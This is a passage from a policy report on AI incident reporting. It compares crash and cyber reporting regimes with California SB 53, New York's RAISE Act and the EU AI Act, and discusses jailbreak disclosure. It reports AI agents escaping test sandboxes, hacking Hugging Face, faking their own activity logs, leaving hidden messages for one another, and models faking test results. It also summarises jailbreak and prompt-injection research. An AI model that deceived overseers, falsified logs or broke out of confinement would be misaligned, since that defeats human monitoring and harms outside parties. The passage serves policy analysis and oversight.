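The order also gives a rough idea of how much work reporting takes. NHTSA expects about 9,600 submissions a year from around 110 companies, at two hours each. That averages roughly 175 hours per company, or about a month's work for one person, although some companies will file far more than others. An AI incident would usually take much longer to write up. Even so, an agency that can handle 9,600 submissions a year could presumably handle the 3,000 near misses in the example above, if it had the staff.

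NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to investigate. By the end of 2024, the reports had contributed to investigations of crashes involving six companies, including Tesla and General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, according to a Reuters report summarised in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page says that before the order the agency had few timely sources of crash reports, and that these varied by manufacturer.

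The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. According to Engadget, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by that time. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with advanced driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data in real time than its competitors.

The number of crashes a company reports is roughly the miles its systems drive, times their crashes per mile, times the share of those crashes the company learns about. Only crashes per mile measures how safely the systems drive. The order does not collect mileage, and the share of crashes that companies learn about varies widely. NHTSA explains that one manufacturer may learn of an air bag deployment almost at once because the car has a good data connection, while another may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

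Raw counts of AI incidents in general have the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that they don't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. For example, if a company's cars went from ten crashes per million miles to six while driving three times as far, the company would report 80% more crashes even though its crash rate had fallen by 40%.

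NHTSA defends leaving mileage out. It describes the order as an early warning of possible defects and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the data as valuable for spotting incidents but not for comparing risks. This distinction is reasonable as long as everyone observes it, but newspapers and competitors will compare the totals anyway. That gives companies another reason to dislike the order, which Tesla "despises," according to Reuters' sources.

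After the 2024 election, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order, saying it collected too much data. The administration instead narrowed it from 16 June 2025. The amendment ended a one-day deadline for some reports, exempted some minor crashes and stopped most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. NHTSA says that after reviewing thousands of reports, it found that those of minor "fender benders" were less likely to contain anything it could act on. In 2026 it also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden.

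Arnold and Llerena want AI regulators to be free to cut back in the same way. But Consumer Reports complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the new version did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

Late reporting is also a problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, announced an audit because the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). The threat of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and about $139 million for a related series, evidently did not ensure that Tesla reported on time.

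The public also sees less than the regulator. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report as confidential business information, including the narrative of what happened. Tesla did so for its robotaxis. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that fuller versions, which NHTSA published in 2026, showed that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes. Readers of the redacted reports could have mistaken those crashes for software failures. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found that in November redactions were still limiting what the public could learn.

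AI regulators would also find it harder to verify companies' reports and to compare developers. A crash on a public road usually has witnesses, and NHTSA checks companies' reports against police records, press coverage and consumer complaints. An agent that escapes from a test environment may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs. Crash rates can be calculated per mile driven, but AI has no agreed equivalent measure of use. Developers could rank differently depending on whether incidents are divided by users, completed tasks or hours of agents' work.

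### Cybersecurity

The main lesson from cybersecurity is that compulsory reporting can be slow to take effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require many organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed to help victims, look for patterns and warn others.

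But the duty depends on detailed regulations, which CISA first proposed in April 2024. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and set a new target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It missed that target and a later one of September, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). More than four and a half years after the law passed, nobody had been required to file a report under it, so the law provides no evidence on whether such reports prevent attacks.

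Much of the delay came from arguments over who and what the rule should cover. CISA's proposal would have applied to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected to the cost, the definitions and the overlap with existing rules. The overlap is real, since Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies. A law for a handful of frontier developers should be much easier to put into effect, but if legislators leave the main definitions to an agency, they may still wait years for them.

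CIRCIA also requires the report to come from the organisation that was attacked. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion, if it counted as a covered organisation. OpenAI might have had to report the agents' break-in to its own systems, but not their attack on Hugging Face. A cybersecurity law is therefore a poor substitute for one that applies to the developer of the agents.

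CISA's reporting form, which is voluntary for most organisations, now uses a standard vocabulary of attack techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. This helps officials recognise two reports as parts of the same campaign. An AI authority would lack this advantage, because AI researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents. An official could easily miss that two developers had described the same failure in different words.

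### Regulators and other recipients

Across the nine industries, regulators usually run the compulsory reporting systems because they can penalise companies that don't comply. Agencies without that power tend to run voluntary systems meant for learning, and people may trust these agencies more. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents if a long list of them would make it look bad.

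Wei and Heim cite evidence that products became safer where the public could report problems to a regulator, especially one able to act on them. But in a European Commission poll, only 10% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to a government agency, while 81% reported it to the retailer or service provider and 26% to the manufacturer. Many people use AI through apps made by companies that didn't train the model, so the model's developer may not be the first to hear about a failure.

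Pesticide reporting is a better guide than aviation reporting for this kind of spread-out harm. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all contribute to the American system, which passes information from local to national level. A similar system could suit harms to AI users, but it would add little for incidents inside a developer's test environment, which only the developer's staff are likely to see.

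Usual practice on near misses supports the Frontier Model Forum's position. Compulsory duties in the nine industries generally cover serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. GovAI's proposal to make AI developers report near misses would go further than most industries have. It would also apply to very few companies, so the volume of reports would be less of an obstacle. The small number of companies also makes the failure of the railway scheme more worrying, because if even one or two of the leading AI developers stayed out of a voluntary system, officials would hear nothing from a large part of the industry.

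## Which events must be reported

The table shows the laws of the three American states and the European Union, and the main federal proposals, as they stood in early December 2026. The computing thresholds come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff on METR's website. The date for Illinois comes from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

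| Law or bill | Who must report | Status | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Passed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Passed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California |
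| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | A serious incident |
| FRONTIER Act, AI Incident Reporting Act and S. 5601 | AI developers, if Congress passes them | Federal bills, not law | Each bill would set its own |

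### Who must report

California and the EU both decide which developers to cover by how much computation they use to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer could have to report to the EU but not to California. California's law, SB 53, applies once a company starts training a model above the threshold, even if it never sells the model.

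SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. It also has stricter requirements for "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only them. The law encourages developers of less powerful foundation models to report incidents but doesn't require them to.

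The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) divide developers in the same way. Any frontier developer must report incidents, and large ones must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Paypers' description of the law as limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue therefore seems accurate only for the summaries.

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California followed that September. The United States still has no federal equivalent. A September 2026 explainer by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, describes a bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Its trigger would be much wider than the one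 the states share, since an unsuccessful attempt could be enough. Another proposal in the Senate would let the Secretary of Commerce ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. This could provide some of the same information without requiring companies to report particular events.

The federal bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, though their sponsors can introduce them again. After their victory in November, the Democrats will decide which bills get hearings in both houses. That could help a reporting bill, but President Trump could veto it.

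Some general American laws also apply to AI companies. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal information leak. A control incident could easily fall outside these laws. CNA points out that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

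### The American definition

The three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident has four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
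4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the second category, "catastrophic" means the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Kodama and Chen list the dangers the law is meant to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous cyberattacks; AI systems that commit murder, assault, extortion or theft on their own; and AI systems that evade the control of their developers or users.

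The first three categories leave out some very serious events. If a criminal group stole the weights of a frontier model, the company would have nothing to report under the first category until somebody got hurt, and by then the group might have made many copies. If a chatbot gave a user dangerous medical advice and the user died, the death would probably fall outside all four categories, because nobody stole the model and the developer did not lose control of it in any ordinary sense.

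Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has been harmed. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, and an event must meet all of them. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. The episode must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second element exists because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and reporting every instance would be useless. In April 2026, for example, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the model did so and then built a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had apparently not asked for anything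 beyond the escape and the message. If the later steps had involved deceiving Anthropic, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion covers only the behaviour the test was designed to produce.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage is far below a billion dollars. That rules out the first three categories, so OpenAI had to report the breach only if it met every element of the fourth.

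The evidence of deception is stronger now than it was in July. Arnold and Llerena wrote then that the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR and Redwood published an analysis that, according to Mission Local's summary, found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This element is probably met, because faking a log interferes with monitoring whatever the motive. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not a safety control, but that would only explain why they faked the logs.

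Whether the evaluation exclusion applies depends on how broadly one reads it. KQED described the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena quote narrower wording, which excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not to test whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this element too.

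The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that autonomous hacking makes AI more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in that did limited damage is far from mass injury. However, the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out an autonomous cyberattack, and the law lists both as dangers. The law is also unclear about the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that expected its agents to be dangerous could say that their escape showed nothing new. It would then, perversely, have less to report than a company that was taken by surprise.

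An event must meet every element to be reportable, so moderate doubts about each one can together make it unlikely that a company has to report. Suppose a company's lawyer thought a court had an 80% chance of finding deception, an 80% chance of finding that the evaluation exclusion did not apply, and a 30% chance of finding increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements were independent, the chance that the company had to report would be only 19% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3). These invented figures show why a company could decide in good faith not to report. Arnold and Llerena object that it makes little sense to require answers to these questions before anyone has to report, because a report is supposed to produce the information needed to answer them.

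Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack fell below the threshold. Mission Local did not report which element he thought was missing. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the logs. His conclusion is defensible because of the catastrophic risk element, but it is less clear-cut than his remark suggests.

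Other officials' behaviour is consistent with his view. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". California's attorney general relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law when he sued OpenAI in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is only weak evidence about SB 53, since he may have had other reasons for choosing those claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

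The reporting duties that begin in New York and Illinois in January will not change this, because they use essentially the same definition. New York's law does make it harder for a company to delay reporting by refusing to reach a conclusion. California's deadline runs from discovery, while New York's runs from when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. But a reasonable belief that agents have hacked another company doesn't trigger the duty to report if the hack doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

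Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators were writing for more dangerous systems than existed at the time. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, but Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

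### What the EU requires

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track and record any serious incident and promptly tell the AI Office about it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Systemic risk means the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

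The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is wider than the American definition because one death can be enough, even if it did not result from stolen weights or a loss of control. The death of the user who followed a chatbot's medical advice would probably count, if the advice caused it.

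The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that tells developers how they can comply with the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the events that signatories must report include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act by other means. The Commission has also published guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding.

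The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that it mentions them in three places. Signatories should use information about near misses when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss may require them to update their report on a model or reassess their whole safety framework, but they do not have to report the near miss itself.

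Article 73 places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. The European Commission planned to apply it from August 2026 and published draft guidance and a reporting form. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not affect Article 55, so for another year or more the EU will require reports from the companies that make powerful models but not from most of the companies that put AI to sensitive uses.

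The EU AI Act may also not cover models that have yet to be released. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. Developers normally test models before releasing them, so much of the most dangerous testing could fall outside the law. California's law covers internal use, since its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The state laws therefore apply before release, but their threshold for reporting is very high. The EU's threshold is lower but may not apply until a model is released.

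### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but that does not show whether it had to. The Act's definition is not much easier to apply than California's.

No account of the breach mentions a death, harm to anyone's health or disruption of critical infrastructure. A violation of fundamental rights could have been the simplest ground for reporting, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the attack did not affect other customers' models or datasets, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the known rogue attacks exposed no personal data. The remaining ground is serious harm to property. The agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private repositories, so Hugging Face clearly suffered a loss, but it is debatable whether the cost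 of rebuilding computers and the exposure of private code amount to serious harm.

The Code makes the case for reporting much stronger. A break-in on this scale looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. But the Code is a guide to compliance and cannot change the Act's definition. If a court decided that the definition did not cover cybersecurity breaches that caused no further harm, OpenAI might have broken the commitment it made by signing the Code, but not the Act itself.

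Lawyers disagree about whether the breach had to be reported. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to support the view that the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers say that the Act's research exemption covers testing. On this reading, the research model, which did most of the damage, is also the one most clearly outside the law, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The exemption would help OpenAI less with GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in Europe.

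The Commission seems to take a different view. According to Hardwareluxx, an official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, but for Hugging Face the conditions were real. It would make sense to exempt laboratory work only while it stays in the laboratory, but no court has yet interpreted the Act that way.

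The companies' notifications do little to resolve the matter. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies informed them of their incidents before going public. Constantin, relaying Euronews, describes the documents the companies handed over as voluntary. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and asked for more. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has confirmed that the office sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. She did not name the companies, and such a request does not mean that the office has found anyone broke the law.

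OpenAI's other decisions do not show a clear rule either. In the spring, its agents took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits there, according to Bénin Web TV's *L’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Hennis finds it hard to fit the incident into any part of the Act's definition, but he and Bénin Web TV both say the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported it.

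Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published 11 days later, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki episode. The accounts saying that it did are more convincing, because they name the Commission spokesman who confirmed the filing. Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that OpenAI's agents used in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

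If the accounts of both the filing and the omission are correct, OpenAI reported the takeover of an obscure wiki but not an alleged attempt to attack a registry that many programmers rely on. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret its duty narrowly. The wiki report counts against that inference, as does Hennis's explanation of why a company might report more than it has to. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing is a fairly low-risk way to stay on good terms with the Commission when the law is unclear, though this is a reason to file only while companies want the Commission's goodwill.

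### Harm, control incidents, near misses and capabilities

A law could require a report when an AI system causes serious harm, when a control incident occurs, when there is a near miss, or when a developer finds that a model has a dangerous capability. The next table applies each trigger to two real and three invented events. A near-miss rule normally supplements a rule about incidents, so the near-miss column shows only what such a rule would add.

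| Event | Serious harm | Control incident | Near miss | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission in May | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| An agent finds a working password for an outside server, but an engineer happens to end the test | No | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's advice puts a user in hospital | Yes | No | No | No |
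| A test shows that a well-confined model can break into secure networks | No | No | No | Yes |

A harm trigger is the easiest to justify to a company, because few people would defend silence about a death. It also catches misuse and bad advice, which a control trigger misses. But it gives no warning of the first disaster of a given kind. It can also lead to too many reports if the rule doesn't specify how strong the link between the system and the harm must be. Some users of a popular chatbot will fall ill or die soon after using it, usually for unrelated reasons.

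A control trigger would have required reports of the July breach, whatever the damage, and of the escape in May. It would not cover a criminal who persuades a model to write malware or a thief who copies its weights, because a person is in charge in both cases. Arnold and Llerena warn against relying on the phrase "loss of control" alone, since it is hard to define and arguably does not fit the Hugging Face case. This report's definition of a control incident avoids part of that problem because it depends on what the agent did, not on whether the developer could still have stopped it.

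Developers could still disagree about what "significant" means in that definition. Earlier in 2026, METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead of doing the work. This deceives the person checking the result, but if every such deception counted, developers would have to report thousands of them. A rule could avoid this by covering only actions that cross a boundary between computer systems, disable or falsify monitoring, or affect somebody outside the company. That rule would exclude the fake screenshot but include the faked logs.

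With a limit like that, there might be few reports. After the July breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. California's attorney general has described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". It is unclear what he counted, but an authority could easily read 80 reports. These figures are probably too low, because they include only what companies and outsiders have found so far.

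Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a narrower proposal from OpenAI, which wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps a real attempt on RubyGems. It would probably not cover the takeover of a public wiki, which contains nothing confidential, or an escape that had not yet threatened anyone else. The passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring rather than reporting. The proposal is still a notable concession, because OpenAI's own agents would have triggered the rule.

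Near misses are harder to put into law, because a near miss is defined by something that did not happen. Two honest companies could read the same log and disagree about how easily the agent could have caused an incident. The definition could also greatly change the number of reports. Suppose that in 1% of Anthropic's 140,000 runs, an agent tried to reach an outside address and a firewall stopped it. A rule that counted every blocked attempt would produce 1,400 reports, compared with the three incidents that Anthropic found. If the rule covered only attempts that had got past every barrier but the last, and one in a hundred had done so, there would be 14. Both percentages are invented, but they show that how a law defines near misses could matter more than whether it includes them at all.

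This suggests an answer to the Frontier Model Forum's objection that a broad reporting duty would give officials more reports than they could handle. A law could list particular near misses, such as an agent obtaining a working password for an outside system, or an escape stopped only by the last remaining safeguard. Companies would then have less to interpret. But a list covers only the dangers its drafters have thought of, and some of the most useful near misses will be surprising, so regulators would need the power to add to it.

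A state could require a full report only for the worst near misses, and have developers include the number and type of near misses in their regular risk summaries. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will do the same from January 2027. With near misses included, officials would see whether escapes were becoming more common without reading about each blocked connection. Summaries would arrive later than immediate reports, so they would be better for spotting trends than for responding to emergencies. But if one last firewall had stopped OpenAI's agents in May, a summary at the end of June could still have reached the state before the attack in July.

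The case for including near misses is also stronger for AI than for older industries. Railways can learn which failures are dangerous from a long record of accidents. Frontier AI has had few serious incidents, so near misses make up a larger share of the available evidence. But companies that follow the EU's Code should already be looking at their near misses, so some of the value of a wider duty depends on whether outsiders would notice things that the companies do not, which nobody has tested.

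A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give the earliest warning, because nothing has to go wrong first. The quarterly summaries are a weak version, since they cover any assessment a developer makes but let the developer choose much of what to assess. A stricter rule might require a report whenever a model passed a set test, such as breaking into a secure network without help. The test would need frequent revision. Most new models are more capable than their predecessors, so a fixed threshold that is useful one year could soon apply to every release and give officials no useful information.

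Capability is also a poor guide to how carefully a company confines its models. In Anthropic's three incidents, a configuration error left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got into systems that had weak passwords or none, without needing any newly discovered flaw. A capability rule might have flagged the models but would not have revealed the faulty test environments, which the company needed to fix.

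All these triggers are easiest to apply to a single event with a single cause. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that incidents take this form. Their examples include pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that raised prices by reacting to one another, although nobody had told them to coordinate. No single price change would have looked like an incident. OpenAI's message board raises a similar difficulty. One agent leaving a note on a server is trivial, and perhaps so is the next, but hundreds of the agents that used the board later joined an attack. If a law requires developers to judge whether each event is serious enough to report, they could miss the point at which the notes became dangerous, unless the law also requires them to count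 related events together.

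## Reporting vulnerabilities before they cause harm

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only after an incident. A vulnerability can exist in a model or test environment for months without causing one, and someone could fix it in that time. The software industry has dealt with this problem for decades, and most ideas for reporting AI vulnerabilities start from its methods.

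### How software makers handle vulnerabilities

In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free tool the foundation maintains and a huge number of programs use to keep logs. An attacker who got Log4j to record a certain line of text could take over the computer. The foundation's volunteers began writing a fix. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, received a public identifier, CVE-2021-44228, and a severity score of 10 out of 10. Attackers were already exploiting it by the time most users heard of the fix in December.

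Apart from the bad outcome, this is the usual procedure, known to specialists as coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and gives it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix the flaw before making it public. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several makers, a coordinator can step in. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme and ensures that everyone is discussing the same flaw. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and helps users decide what to patch first.

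Users still have to install the fix after publication, and they have less time to do so than before. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to create an exploit (working attack code) within minutes of a new flaw being discovered.

Most of this procedure is based on custom. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) says that voluntary sharing has done more than law to shape how companies disclose vulnerabilities.

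### Why AI weaknesses fit badly

Some AI weaknesses go through this procedure without much trouble. In 2025 the security company Aim announced that an outsider could steal a company's private data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim had privately reported the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and gave it a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3.

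Jailbreaks are much harder to deal with than ordinary security bugs. When OpenAI began paying people who found security bugs in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, explaining that they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. It has since offered rewards for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a class of dangerous requests, but the difficulty it described remains.

A software patch can often remove a flaw without affecting the rest of the program, but fixing a jailbreak usually has side effects. Developers usually train the model or a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) to recognise more jailbreak attempts, and it then mistakes some harmless requests for attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, its newest public model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),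 the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Fixing every minor jailbreak this way would gradually make the model less useful.

The same prompt can also fail on one attempt and work on the next. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A technique that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 89% of the harmful requests tested when each was tried in up to 10,000 random variations. A report that a jailbreak "works", or a reply that the developer has "fixed" it, means little unless it gives a success rate and the number of attempts.

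The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to find strings of text that defeat safeguards, then tried the strings on commercial models whose internals they could not inspect. The strings often worked on models from OpenAI and Google, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Someone who finds such a string may need to tell every major developer. The first company to announce a fix could alert attackers to a weakness that its competitors still have.

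Nor does the industry agree on how to score a jailbreak's severity. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

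- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", the overall level is 0 and scoring stops.

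Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposed scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. But the basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and doesn't change when attackers find another way to do the same damage. On Anthropic's scale, jailbreaks of other companies' models would be rated less severe if a competitor released a powerful model with weak safeguards. That makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first, since fixing its own model would achieve little if attackers could switch to another. It is a worse basis for a legal reporting threshold, because a jailbreak could stop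 being reportable while the overall danger was growing. A developer scoring its own model would also have an incentive to find that other models were just as dangerous.

### Proposals for AI flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. The proposal covers "flaws", which include security vulnerabilities as well as unsafe or otherwise undesirable behaviour. Outside researchers would file standard reports, developers would run programmes to receive them, and a central body would pass each report to all the companies it might concern.

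A central reporting body matters most for jailbreaks that work on several models. Without one, a researcher has to guess which other models have the weakness and find the right person to tell at each company. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output private details from its training data. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. This was straightforward because they had only one company to contact and were experienced researchers who knew the conventions.

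The proposal depends on companies' cooperation, so an authority would not learn through it about flaws that a company's own staff find. It also calls for companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Alongside this, the law could require developers to report the most serious flaws to the state, while outsiders would report to the developer and the central body.

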